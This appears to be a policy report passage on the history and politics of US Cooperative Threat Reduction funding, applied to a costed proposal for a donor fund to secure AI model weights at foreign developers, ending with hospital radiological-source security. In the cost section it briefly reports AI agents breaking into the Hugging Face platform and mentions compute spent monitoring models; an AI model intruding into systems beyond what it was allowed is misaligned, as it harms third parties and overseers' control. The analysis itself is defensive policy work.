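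The Kyiv science centre has lost its main founding donor, the United States, which had supplied 72 percent of its project money up to March 2001. On 7 January 2026 the Trump administration ordered the country's withdrawal from 66 international organisations, including the centre, according to Euromaidan Press' *Trump cuts US from nuclear non-proliferation center* (2026). The order's full title, in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), calls the organisations contrary to American interests. By then the centre had already moved into training, partly funded by another donor. In September 2025 it used European Union money to teach doctors and emergency crews in Baku, Azerbaijan, how to treat victims of chemical, biological and radiological attacks.

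## Political opposition in donor and recipient countries

Threat reduction depended on American legislators voting defence money for a country that had recently aimed missiles at them, and on Russian officials letting their old enemy's engineers near weapons sites. Some people in both countries thought this was foolish. American opponents limited what the money could buy but rarely limited the amount. Russian opponents prevailed after 20 years, and the work in Russia stopped.

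### Two attempts in November 1991

In the first attempt, Sam Nunn and Les Aspin, who chaired the Senate and House Armed Services Committees, put $1 billion of Soviet aid, for humanitarian needs and dismantling weapons, into a $291 billion defence bill. The Los Angeles Times article *$1-Billion Soviet Aid Plan Cut From Pentagon’s Bill* describes how they had to take it out within days. Conservative Republicans attacked the plan first. But Democrats had been accusing President George H. W. Bush of ignoring problems at home, and one of them, Harris Wofford, had just won an upset Senate election in Pennsylvania by stressing domestic needs. Bush gave the plan no help, saying only that he had "no objection" to it. Colleagues told Nunn that they agreed with him but that their constituents wanted help for Americans first.

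The cost was a third of one percent of the bill, so its size was probably not the main objection. A week later, senators led by Richard Lugar tried again with a narrower case. They and a Harvard study released at the same time warned that weapons could scatter as the Soviet Union fell apart, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Funds Sought to Control Soviet ‘Loose Nukes’*. The senators' version let the president take up to one-sixth of one percent of the defence budget, or about $485 million, to help deactivate nearly 15,000 tactical weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Votes $700 Million for Soviet Aid*.

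The Senate passed the Nunn–Lugar Act by 86 votes to 8, according to the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank that later wanted the programme abolished. The House passed it by voice vote, Lugar recalled in an interview with the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The final sum was $400 million. Legislators who would not vote for aid to Russians supported the act as protection from Russian weapons.

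The money for Cooperative Threat Reduction came out of existing defence accounts, and the Bush administration thought the programme premature. It spent less than $30 million in the first year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs* (2003). By the end of fiscal year 1994, authority to spend $329 million had lapsed. Heather Wilson, later a member of Congress, wrote that the first purchases, such as armoured blankets and rail cars, came from "a laundry list" of ideas that officials had picked up at cocktail parties with the Russian delegation.

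### What the House cut and the Senate restored

Each year the US president had to certify that every recipient was "committed" to six things: paying a substantial share, forgoing excessive military modernisation, not reusing material from destroyed warheads, letting Americans verify the destruction, complying with arms control agreements, and respecting human rights. Because the law required only a commitment, a president could rely on foreign leaders' promises. The Clinton administration doubted Russia's compliance with the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, but it certified Russia partly because President Yeltsin had said he would resolve those doubts. It certified all four recipients through fiscal year 1997, then stopped certifying Belarus because of human rights abuses.

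In 1995 the House voted 244 to 180 for a stricter test, which would stop the money unless Clinton could certify that Russia had no offensive biological weapons programme, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. House Passes Provisional Russia Aid Cut*. The amendment's author, Robert Dornan, complained a year later that negotiations with the Senate had gutted it. In May 1996 Gerald Solomon of New York proposed ten conditions on the money. Among other things, Russia would have to stop its offensive in Chechnya, stop modernising its nuclear arsenal and give Cuba no intelligence. In the debate, printed in the Congressional Record (1996), Ronald Dellums of California asked how any president could be certain that Russia was giving Cuba no intelligence. Solomon's conditions did not become law.

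Congress restricted what the programme could buy. For fiscal year 1996 it banned spending on housing for retired officers and on peacekeeping exercises. The next year it added environmental clean-up, job retraining and the conversion of arms factories, and in fiscal year 2000 it made the bans permanent. Solomon objected to housing Russian officers while American troops lived in poor homes. Defense Secretary William Perry had argued that several former Soviet republics could not legally disband a missile unit until its officers had somewhere to live. The housing ban doesn't seem to have kept the warheads in those republics, since they were all back in Russia by the end of 1996.

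The table shows the Pentagon's CTR money in the years when House opposition was strongest. The figures come from the Congressional Research Service.

| Fiscal year | Administration's request (millions of dollars) | House version | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 327.9 | 302.9 | 364.9 |
| 1998 | 382.2 | 284.7 | 382.2 |
| 1999 | 442.4 | 414.4 | 440.4 |
| 2000 | 475.5 | 444.1 | 475.5 |
| 2001 | 458.4 | 433.4 | 433.4 |
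| Total | 2,086.4 | 1,879.5 | 2,096.4 |

The House tried to cut the administration's requests by a tenth, but Congress approved slightly more than requested. The Senate restored the money in four of the five years. The House had more success in opposing the chemical weapons destruction plant at Shchuch'ye. Its National Security Committee argued that Russian chemical weapons were more of an environmental problem than a threat to Americans, and Congress barred any spending on building the plant for fiscal years 2000 and 2001.

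George W. Bush's administration reviewed all the programmes in Russia in 2001, and supporters feared deep cuts. Donald Rumsfeld, the new defence secretary, had said that Russia should not ask for more dismantling money while it was building new weapons. A task force had told the Energy Department in January 2001 that theft from Russian stores was the most urgent unmet security threat to the United States. The first Bush budget nevertheless proposed $138.8 million for the department's MPC&A programme, when the department had planned to ask for more than $200 million. The attacks of 11 September persuaded legislators, as the task force had not, and Congress raised the sum to about $179 million and added $120 million in emergency money. The review ended with a promise to expand some of the work.

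In 2002 the Bush administration refused to certify that Russia was complying with the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, and asked Congress for the power to waive the certification requirement. Funding for fiscal year 2003 was delayed until Congress agreed. The requirement was meant to put pressure on Russia, but it held up an American programme.

The ban on NNSA funding for most new work in Russia, which began in fiscal year 2015, has been much harder to get around. At first the energy secretary could waive it by sending Congress a justification and waiting 15 days. Since fiscal year 2017 a waiver has required an urgent nuclear threat in Russia and the agreement of the defence secretary and the secretary of state. As of a February 2020 GAO report, no energy secretary had used the waiver.

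### Does the aid pay for new weapons?

Opponents mainly argued that money is fungible, so a dollar given for one purpose frees a dollar for another. Henry Hyde, a senior House Republican, said he had not wanted to vote for Solomon's amendment but changed his mind because Russia had just tested a new missile. The Cato Institute argued in 1996 that the programme had freed Russian money for the war in Chechnya.

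How much money American aid frees in Russia's budget depends on what Russia would have done without it. Suppose the United States spends $300 million on scrapping Russian missiles, and Russia could have done the same work at half the price. If Russia would have scrapped all the missiles itself, the aid frees $150 million and leads to no extra disarmament. If it would have scrapped half, the aid frees $75 million, and the other half are scrapped only because of the aid. If it would have scrapped none, the aid frees nothing.

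The two sides were therefore arguing about whether Russia would disarm without American money, which was unknown. Solomon quoted a 1994 GAO finding that Russia could meet its obligations under the START I arms treaty without American help. John Murtha, a Democrat from Pennsylvania, replied that without the money the Russians "just would not demilitarize". The Clinton administration accepted that Russia could probably comply with START I alone, but said that the aid made the reductions faster and safer. That is a reasonable defence, but it concedes that the aid freed some Russian money.

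The programme can't have freed very much money for the Russian military. Solomon said that Russia had spent $5 billion on the war in Chechnya and $2 billion on new submarines. His ally Martin Hoke put American spending under the programme so far at $500 million. Even if each of those dollars had freed a dollar of Russian money, the total would have covered about 7 percent of what Russia spent on the war and the submarines. Lee Hamilton, a Democrat from Indiana, pointed out that the Russian defence budget had fallen to 45 percent of its 1992 level, so any freed money was slowing a decline.

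Opponents also applied the argument that aid frees the recipient's own money to the wrong projects. The argument is strongest for missiles and silos, which Russia had promised by treaty to destroy, yet these were the "core" projects that House Republicans most wanted to protect. It is much weaker for locks and inventories at uranium stores. An owner who counts only its own losses would not have bought most of them, so aid can free only the little it would have spent.

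### Waste, ability to pay and bad conduct

Opponents had better evidence when they complained of waste. Todd Tiahrt of Kansas told the House that the programme had helped fly about 150 Russian soldiers to an army base in his state, where they looked at American equipment and took a bus to see an exhibition of the tsars' treasures. GAO reported in 1994 that nobody had yet audited how the recipients used the aid. In 1999 it found that Russian institutes had received only about a third of the money for one Energy Department programme for weapons scientists. The largest loss was the idle fuel plant at Krasnoyarsk, after which Duncan Hunter of California wrote a provision into the House defence bill requiring American managers at project sites.

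There is far less evidence that Russia diverted the aid to its own weapons programmes. Nunn replied to this charge that Russia received equipment and know-how, not cash, and that it is hard to turn a missile-cutting machine into a submarine. The grants to scientists are the exception, since they paid people who could keep working on weapons in the rest of their time.

The claim that Russia could afford the work became more accurate over time. In the late 1990s Russia could not pay its share of the storage building at Mayak. American officials planned to limit the U.S. contribution to $275 million and denied that they would pay Russia's part. The United States eventually spent about $335 million, 22 percent more than planned. By 2012 Russia could pay for much of the remaining work and said that it could.

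Requiring matching money is a better test than ability to pay, because an owner can have the money and still not spend it. The House committee became willing to fund the Shchuch'ye plant again in fiscal year 2002 as long as Russia kept up its own contributions and other countries helped. Such a condition shows whether an owner is willing to spend, and a recipient can't meet it with statements alone.

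The last objection was that aid rewards bad conduct. Supporters mostly shared the complaints about Russia's behaviour. Perry wrote that he understood the concerns behind Solomon's amendment, but that ending the programme would severely damage American security. Dellums argued that if the Russians were as bad as Solomon said, "those are the very people we want to help dismantle the weapons".

Withholding aid does not appear to have improved the Belarusian government's behaviour. Belarus lost its certification for fiscal year 1998, but in 2010 President Lukashenko was still cracking down on his opponents, and when Washington imposed new sanctions, he stopped sending the country's uranium to Russia. This is only limited evidence, because Belarus is one country and had little to lose, having received only about $68 million from the programme. Russia had much more at stake, but $300 million or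 $400 million a year, spent mainly through American firms, still gave Washington little influence over a war costing billions. Conditions worked better when they concerned the project itself. In 2004, for instance, the Pentagon stopped construction at Shchuch'ye until Russia dropped a demand about a boiler house.

### Suspicion and pride in Moscow

Many Russian officials suspected that American help was a cover for spying. Some would not let Americans into sensitive nuclear sites unless Russians could visit the equivalent sites in the United States. The Ministry of Atomic Energy, which held most of the nuclear material outside weapons, was the most reluctant.

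The suspicion had some basis, because the Americans did value what they learned. Energy Department officials told GAO that site visits had shown them the state of Russian security. In 2019 NNSA complained to Congress that the funding ban "denies NNSA the insights necessary to directly monitor nuclear material security in Russia". Americans would see this as a sensible wish to know whether the material was still protected, but a Russian security officer could cite it as proof that inspection had been the purpose all along.

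Reciprocal visits would have helped ease suspicion in Moscow, but in Congress they looked like a waste of defence money. Tiahrt complained about Russians visiting an American base.

Russian officials also disliked being treated as aid recipients. The American experts and officials GAO interviewed expected Russia to want an equal partnership in any future work, and not to want to be seen taking money for fences and cameras. But Russian sites often couldn't pay for their own staff to travel to a workshop, so the United States would probably still have paid for most of a formally equal partnership.

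### The breaks of 2012 and 2014

In March 2012, 20 years after the programme started, the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* still listed Russian access and the waiver of certification among the disputed questions. Two months later Lugar lost his bid for a seventh term, and that summer he travelled to Russia. The umbrella agreement was due to expire in June 2013. In September 2012 Russia ordered the US Agency for International Development, the main American aid agency, to leave the country, and in October it announced that it would not renew the agreement on the old terms.

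Russia was rejecting a particular relationship more than cooperation itself, since it accepted a replacement agreement that let the Energy Department's projects continue. In September 2013 Russia and the United States signed an agreement on joint nuclear research, which was closer to the partnership of equals that Moscow wanted.

The war in Ukraine ended nearly all nuclear security cooperation between the United States and Russia. The United States imposed sanctions after Russia's intervention there in 2014, and Russia stopped most of the joint work that December. Congress, for its own reasons, banned funding for the work in fiscal year 2015, and the ban took effect at about the same time. Either government's decision was enough to end the work, so lifting the American ban would not be enough to restart it. GAO could not determine whether lifting the ban would make any difference, because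 Russian officials refused to meet its auditors.

According to the people GAO interviewed, Russia will not discuss nuclear security unless the United States also discusses nuclear energy, safety and science, which American officials have refused to do. The research agreement is suspended. The two countries do not lack ideas for joint work. In February 2017 an American and a Russian non-governmental organisation jointly listed 51 nuclear projects that would benefit both countries, including research on protecting storage sites from drones.

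### The laboratories in Georgia and Ukraine

After CTR expanded into biology, Russia began to denounce the programme's work in other countries. In October 2018 the Russian Defence Ministry accused the United States of secret biological weapons work at a Pentagon-funded public health laboratory in Tbilisi, Georgia, named after Lugar. Georgia invited foreign experts to inspect the laboratory the following month, and they found nothing inconsistent with peaceful work.

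In March 2022, days after invading Ukraine, Russia made the same accusation about laboratories there. The Pentagon said it had spent about $200 million since 2005 on 46 Ukrainian laboratories, clinics and diagnostic sites, to store pathogens safely and detect outbreaks. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine. In November, Russia asked the council to set up an investigation. Only Russia and China voted for it, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and the other ten members abstained.

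No public evidence supports the accusations of weapons work, but they are easy to make. A laboratory that studies anthrax to protect cattle keeps anthrax in its freezers, and no photograph can prove that its staff will never misuse it. Putting the programme in the defence budget helped its sponsors in Congress say that it was not foreign aid, but it added to suspicion abroad because it meant that the American military paid for disease laboratories in places such as Tbilisi and Kyiv. Donors that choose a budget line to satisfy their own legislature therefore also affect how people abroad see the work.

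### What kept the money coming, and what is left in 2026

In 1996, Joseph Kennedy of Massachusetts and Dellums defended the programme in the House partly by saying that the vast majority of its money went to American companies. Large dismantling contracts gave those companies an interest in the programme's next budget. Work on disease surveillance and laboratory training abroad probably gives fewer American companies that interest, and the programme's budget is now well below its 2014 level.

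Supporters could also count the programme's results, and they repeatedly cited the 3,800 warheads taken off deployment and the 800 launchers destroyed. Solomon answered that Russia had not destroyed a single warhead with the money, and the administration had to explain that this had never been the aim. Even so, the totals were large and easy to understand. The biological work has no comparable totals, and the uranium removals that NNSA can still count have shrunk to 15 or 20 kilograms a year. A programme to protect AI model weights would have the same problem, since nobody can count the thefts it prevents.

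Sponsors in both parties mattered most when the House and Senate disagreed over funding. The Congressional Research Service attributes the Senate's higher funding figures partly to the continued support of Nunn, Lugar and another Republican, Pete Domenici. Nunn left the Senate in 1997. When Lugar lost his seat, Time's *Nunn-Lugar No Longer?* suggested that the programme might be ending with its sponsors' Senate careers. The programme survived, and Congress was still adding money to the administration's request for 2021. But the House resolution of April 2026 in favour of steadier nuclear security funding had 11 sponsors, all Democrats.

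Funding has lasted best in the defence budget. The House has historically been less willing than the Senate to pay for foreign aid, and a defence budget line lets supporters present the work as defence. CTR still received money for fiscal year 2026, whereas in January 2026 the president ordered the United States to withdraw from the Kyiv science centre, which had depended on State Department money. But being in the defence budget also exposes CTR to changes in defence policy. The push to make allies carry more of the burden, for example, has already led to a request to cut CTR in 2027.

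American security assistance has also become more openly political. PBS News' *U.S. pulls millions in military aid from Europe and Mideast* (2026) reported in September that the administration was moving tens of millions of dollars in military aid to conservative-leaning governments in Central and South America. This aid is separate from the CTR budget, but if officials chose CTR's partners in the same way, the programme would lose much of its value, because badly guarded laboratories and uranium stores are not all in friendly countries.

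## What it costs to secure AI model weights, and which states need help

The cost of protecting AI model weights depends on which attacker the protection has to stop. Basic protection for a small developer might cost a few million dollars a year, while one estimate for the strongest protection is tens of billions. It is less clear who would receive the money if a legislature paid for protection abroad. The most obvious candidates are in France, Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, none of which is poor.

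### RAND's five levels

RAND's 2024 report on weight security sorts developers into levels by the attackers they could probably stop. Each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it. The table lists a small sample of the measures.

| Level | Attacker | Measures added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who pick targets at random | Access controls, a log of who used them, a cloud provider's data centre |
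| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Encrypted weights on servers only, guards, security staff always available |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, terrorist groups, dishonest employees | Few people with access, software that makes copying hard, elite outside testers |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, no personal devices nearby, integrity tests for staff, vetting of investors |
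| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priority | An isolated network, supervised access for everyone, very few trusted suppliers |

RAND also recommends independent layers of defence, two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so that a single failure doesn't expose the weights.

Weights are easier to guard than uranium in one respect, because the files are huge. RAND estimated in 2024 that leading models took up terabytes. If a building's outgoing connection carries only 100 kilobytes a second, a two-terabyte file would take about 231 days to send out. The same connection can still send customers about 17,000 words of text a second, at six bytes a word. At SL4, the hardware enforces this limit, so a thief who controls the software can't lift it. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought the limit would be extremely useful and cost little, while others thought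 it would fail and get in the way of legitimate work.

They agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more at each higher level. Opinions on the top two levels ranged from thinking SL3 measures would stop anyone to thinking nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. A donor could therefore be fairly confident of what a grant for SL2 would buy, but much less confident about SL4.

### Where the leading developers stand in 2026

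RAND offers its levels as a guide, not a compliance test, so a company's level is usually its own judgment or a commentator's. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from spring 2026, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. It credits Anthropic with some progress towards SL4, such as letting only approved programs run. It also lists lapses, including one in April 2026 when a group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model without permission. Using a model is different from copying its weights, but contractors are among the risks SL3 is meant to control.

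In April 2026, Google raised its recommended security level for models that could help someone do severe harm from SL2 to "Security Level 2+", according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the change. The plus stands for measures against insiders and well-funded criminals, including background checks on staff with sensitive access.

However, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows the company to accept weaker security if it matches what other developers give to similar models. If every company had this clause, they could all keep their security weak by matching one another. The framework also calls the safety and security of advanced models "a global public good" and says that protective measures work only if all relevant organisations adopt them.

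The security section of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes encryption, approval by more than one person, limits on how fast staff can access the weights, and screening of employees and contractors, but it names no RAND level. Anthropic says its model weights are highly protected against theft by most attackers, and it aims to harden its systems broadly by July 2027. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, though it had done little on the physical security those environments would need.

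In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve. The biggest change since then came in August 2026, when RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* concluded that developers could now build SL5 sites with proven technology. These sites would run finished models but not train new ones. They would have few connections, fixed software and very restricted entry, so RAND recommends them for national security and emergency work, not for ordinary business.

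*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard meant to enable leading laboratories to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. It is designed against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion. The draft starts with whatever takes longest, such as secure buildings and chips that protect the weights even if the rest of the computer is compromised. Chipmakers need years to develop such features, and buyers have to ask for them while the chip is still being designed. A small developer is unlikely to persuade a chipmaker to add them, but it could buy the chips once larger customers had persuaded the chipmaker to do so.

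### What the highest level would cost

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 report, proposes an American government programme to make SL5 available. Federal agencies would check AI companies' software for weaknesses, pay for research on tamper-resistant hardware, help to screen staff and stage regular mock attacks. The government would first build small pilot sites that run models without training them. Full-scale facilities would follow, owned by the government and run like the Energy Department's national laboratories.

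Nevo puts the cost of the full-scale facilities at "tens of billions" of dollars. Even at the low end, $20 billion, that equals the total the G8 promised the Global Partnership over ten years. Nevo doesn't separate the cost of security from that of the data centres, which would be expensive without it.

The other published evidence is mostly about disruption. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that tighter security in its research systems brought "great cost and delays", but gives no sum. After its own AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, the company paused one kind of training for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in August. Monitoring the models took about 20 percent as much computing as the work being monitored. That figure is for supervising AI systems, so it is a poor guide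 to the cost of stopping thieves, although Thiergart and colleagues expect the defences against AI systems and against thieves to overlap substantially.

A donor could buy servers for a company but would be unlikely to compensate it for slower research. Research slows more at higher security levels, and RAND warns that SL4 requires much larger sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the levels below it. A company therefore has a reason to refuse even free equipment.

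### One-off, yearly and shared costs

RAND's benchmarks list security measures but not their prices, so the budget for a small developer in this section uses invented figures. It assumes the developer is aiming for SL3, the lowest level that protects against dishonest employees. SL4 requires staff with experience defending against hostile intelligence agencies, who are scarce even in rich countries.

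Some costs come only once, such as moving the weights to dedicated machines, rebuilding the developer's networks and controlling who enters the rooms where the machines are kept. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects coordinated effort to deliver some improvements fairly quickly, while others, such as securing buildings and hardware supply, would probably take years.

Staff are likely to be the largest yearly cost. A year has 8,760 hours and one person works about 1,700 of them, so it takes about five people to fill one post day and night, and ten to keep two people on duty. Round-the-clock staffing also matters more now because the time from discovering a software flaw to having a working way to exploit it has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. A developer that installs updates once a month is now exposed for most of the month.

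| Item for one developer | Type | Millions of dollars (assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated servers and storage | One-off | 4.0 |
| Guarded rooms and entry controls | One-off | 2.0 |
| New networks and first staff checks | One-off | 2.0 |
| Upkeep at 15 percent of the one-off costs | Yearly | 1.2 |
| Ten people for round-the-clock cover, at $150,000 each | Yearly | 1.5 |
| Eight security engineers, at $200,000 each | Yearly | 1.6 |
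| Outside testers | Yearly | 0.7 |

The one-off costs total $8 million and the yearly costs $5 million. The yearly figure covers staff pay as well as upkeep, which is set at 15 percent, the rate assumed earlier for alarms and cameras in Russia. Over five years the developer would spend $25 million on running costs, about three times the price of the equipment.

Many developers could share other costs. Each needs software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, and one good version could serve them all. They could also share courses and a team of expert testers. The standards are already free to read. Anthropic has said it will share some security tools, which would lower these costs.

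### Who would need help

A fund would look for developers outside the United States and China that hold valuable unpublished weights. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies with written policies on severe risks from their models. Nine are American, and the other three are Cohere, Naver and G42. The candidates in the table are those three and Mistral, which Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) calls the top European AI company.

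| Developer | Country | A major backer | Reason to consider it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | France | ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making machines, which invested €1.3 billion in 2025 | Last place in the index, and an earlier leak |
| Cohere | Canada | The Canadian government, which promised up to C$240 million in 2024 | Sells models to businesses and governments |
| Naver | South Korea | Its shareholders, since it is a listed internet company | Builds its own models for the Korean market |
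| G42 | United Arab Emirates | Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion in 2024 | Closely tied to a state with large AI ambitions |

The case for helping Mistral is the most concrete, because one of the two leaked models that RAND had in mind in 2024 was Mistral's, from January of that year. The other was Meta's, from 2023. But the index covers safety in general, so Mistral's failing grade does not measure how well it guards its weights. Mistral has also published many of its models, which therefore need no guarding, so a fund would first have to ask each company what it keeps secret.

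All four could probably pay $5 million a year. Their problem is closer to that of the uranium owner who could afford radiation monitors but would gain too little from them. Nevo makes the same argument about American companies, and adds that a company loses ground if it spends heavily on security and its competitors don't. A grant to developers like these would have to change how they choose to spend money they already have.

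A shortage of skilled staff is a better reason for outside help. RAND's SL3 requires a security team that has dealt with persistent, well-organised attackers, and a company in Toronto or Seoul has to compete for such people with banks and the American AI companies. The governments of all four states could supply some of the expertise through their own cyber security agencies.

Only four of the table's ten places are filled. Public laboratories and universities in poorer countries could fill the others if they trained a model worth stealing, but a fund for them in 2026 would mostly prepare for future cases. When the nuclear programmes started, by contrast, tonnes of material were already in poorly guarded buildings.

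A developer's own government can also be the threat. RAND assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal the weights in secret, and warns that developers will find it much harder to protect them in countries whose intelligence services use state power against domestic organisations. Better security would do little against an official who can order the company to hand over the weights. Donors would have to consider this before deciding whether to deal with the government or pay the company directly.

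### A yearly budget for ten developers

Suppose the fund supports ten developers for five years and pays all the costs in the previous budget. It spends another $10 million a year on shared software, testing and training, and adds 10 percent for its own staff and lawyers.

| Item | Calculation | Millions of dollars a year |
|---|---|---|
| One-off costs, spread over five years | 10 × 8.0 ÷ 5 | 16.0 |
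| Running costs | 10 × 5.0 | 50.0 |
| Shared services | – | 10.0 |
| The fund's own costs | 10% of 76.0 | 7.6 |
| Total | | 83.6 |

That is a little over twice what the IAEA's Nuclear Security Fund spent in 2024 and about 30 percent of the 2026 CTR budget. It totals $418 million over the five years.

If the fund equipped all ten developers at once and began paying their running costs immediately, it would need $154 million in the first year and $66 million in each of the next four. If donors pledged the average of $83.6 million every year, the fund would be $70 million short in the first year. It could instead equip five developers in each of the first two years, but then five sets of weights would stay badly protected for another year.

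The total depends most on salaries and on the level of security.

| Change in the assumptions | Millions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Developers pay half of the running costs | 56.1 |
| No change | 83.6 |
| Salaries are twice as high | 117.7 |
| SL4 costs five times as much per developer as SL3 | 374.0 |

Doubling the salaries is realistic, given the competition for security engineers. The factor of five for SL4 is a guess, though RAND says that cost and effort rise significantly from one level to the next. If the guess is right, protecting ten developers from ordinary state hacking would cost more than the whole CTR budget. Full SL5 facilities are too expensive, since $20 billion would pay for the basic fund for more than two centuries.

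### Why guard a model weaker than the free ones?

Someone who wants a capable model can download one. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated that the best model with published weights, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI found a longer gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. A company that needs a donor's help to pay its security staff is unlikely to be ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro. If its model is weaker, a thief gains nothing by stealing it that a free download would not provide. The company would lose some business, but that is not a reason for foreign taxpayers to pay for its security.

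Even a model that beats the published models stays ahead only briefly. If a developer trains a new model every year and each one stays ahead for three months, a fund that spends $8.4 million a year protecting the developer's weights pays $2.8 million for each month of useful protection. For the other nine months, published models match the one it is protecting.

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) extends the argument to unpublished models. Once one developer has shown that a capability is possible, better hardware, better algorithms and the spread of knowledge make it cheaper to reproduce, and more groups find it worth acquiring. Securing one copy of the weights can't stop that. With uranium, by contrast, the supply of weapon-usable material is limited and nobody gives it away.

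The objection seems to me right about most general-purpose models that a poorer developer would hold today.

It is weaker for models with unusual training. The gap in months is based on general tests, and a model that does poorly on those can still be dangerous in one subject. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes model versions that leading companies keep for internal research, including some without safeguards and some trained further on biological data to test how much harm they could do. A laboratory in a middle-income country could similarly train a published model on data from its own unpublished pathogen experiments. That would cost far less than training a leading closed model, and no one else would have the resulting model.

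A thief could also steal the experimental data and train a model on it, so guarding the weights helps only if the developer guards the data too. The draft SL5 standard already covers what goes into a model, and RAND has extended its five security levels to algorithmic insights, the research findings that make models better.

Supporters of a fund can also point to the speed of progress. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a British government assessment that AI capabilities on benchmark tasks now double at least every four months, compared with every eight months before. At the old rate, a model three months ahead was about 1.3 times as capable by that measure. At the new rate it is about 1.7 times as capable, and a model six and a half months ahead is about three times as capable. A lead of a few months therefore matters more than it used to, though this mainly strengthens the case for protecting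 the leading companies.

For everyone else, speed matters because security takes longer to build than a model takes to improve. A developer that starts hiring guards and engineers after training a dangerous model will be exposed for months or years. Published models may also fall behind, since the companies that release them could keep the next one secret. Both are reasons to prepare a few developers early, but not to pay for all ten.

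A fund could therefore limit its support to developers whose models can do something dangerous that no published model can. If three of the ten met that test, the yearly budget would fall from $83.6 million to about $33 million, slightly less than the Nuclear Security Fund spent in 2024. The cost per developer would rise from $8.4 million to $10.9 million, because only three developers would share the software, testers and courses meant for ten.

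## Paying private AI developers instead of governments

Almost all the uranium and plutonium that donors paid to protect belonged to states, so a donor could settle most questions with a ministry. The AI developers most likely to need help are companies, with shareholders, creditors and competitors. The closest nuclear precedent for paying a company is an NNSA program that since 2008 has given American hospitals free protection for radioactive material that a terrorist could use. Few sites refused, but one hospital did because it would have had to maintain the equipment.

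### What changes when the owner is a company

A company can't sign an umbrella agreement, because only a government can grant tax exemptions and legal immunity. A foreign donor would therefore need an agreement with the company's government on those matters and a separate contract with the company for the work. The donor could sue the company for breaking that contract, whereas the Pentagon had no remedy for the wasted plant at Krasnoyarsk.

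Access should be easier to arrange. A secrecy law kept Americans out of many Russian weapons sites, whereas a company's managers can usually admit outsiders on their own authority. But they may not control every building that holds the weights, because many developers rent their machines. A Korean company's weights could be on an American firm's computers in a third country, and the donor would need that firm's consent to inspect those computers.

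A company could accept liability for accidents, as Russia did in the 1992 umbrella agreement, but if a stolen model did $1 billion of harm, a small developer would go bankrupt long before it had paid the victims. Hospitals have the same problem with radiological attacks. According to GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024), insurers mostly exclude or restrict cover for such attacks, and people might expect the government to pay for the damage instead. Since taxpayers may bear much of the loss anyway, paying for prevention partly protects their own money.

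Companies also get sold, fail and move, which ministries rarely do. Suppose a donor pays for $8 million of equipment on condition that the developer protects its weights for five years, and a competitor buys the developer after two. The contract could require the buyer to take on the duty or repay the unused three-fifths, $4.8 million. If the developer went bankrupt instead and ordinary creditors recovered 10 cents on the dollar, the donor would get only $480,000, while the administrator tried to sell the company's most valuable assets, which may include the weights. A right to approve the buyer, or to have unsold copies of the weights deleted, would protect the public better than a claim for money, if the courts upheld it.

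Model weights are easy to move. A two-terabyte file takes about four and a half hours to send over a one-gigabit connection, and the guarded room it was stored in does not protect the copy at its new location.

### Free alarms for hospitals

Many hospitals and blood banks have used irradiators containing caesium-137, a highly radioactive substance, to make donated blood safer for some patients. Someone who stole the caesium could pack it around explosives to make a dirty bomb, which would probably kill few people but could make part of a city unusable. An accident in Goiânia, Brazil, in 1987 gives some idea of the damage. Caesium from an abandoned cancer-treatment machine killed four people, badly contaminated 85 houses and caused about $36 million in losses. A hospital whose caesium ended up in a bomb would bear only a small part of such losses.

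NNSA's specialists first assessed a site and designed the upgrade. The hospital then signed a statement accepting responsibility for running, testing and maintaining the equipment once the warranty ended. Contractors then installed cameras, iris scanners, motion detectors, tamper alarms and stronger doors, and sometimes kits inside the irradiator that made the caesium harder to remove. The table gives GAO's findings from 2012.

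| Item | GAO's finding |
|---|---|
| Medical facilities with high-risk sources | 1,503 |
| Facilities upgraded by March 2012 | 321 (21%) |
| Money spent | $105 million |
| Average cost of an upgrade | $317,800 |
| Support after installation, which NNSA paid for | 3 to 5 years, at about $40,000 a year |
| Upkeep after that, which the hospital paid for | about $10,000 a year |
| Facilities that refused | 14 |
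| Planned completion | 2025, at a projected cost of $608 million |

If the average cost leaves out the support that followed, NNSA spent up to $518,000 on a typical site. Over 20 years the hospital would pay another $150,000, or a little over a fifth of the total. The drop from $40,000 to $10,000 a year may not all be savings, because NNSA's figure included visits to check that hospitals were using the equipment properly.

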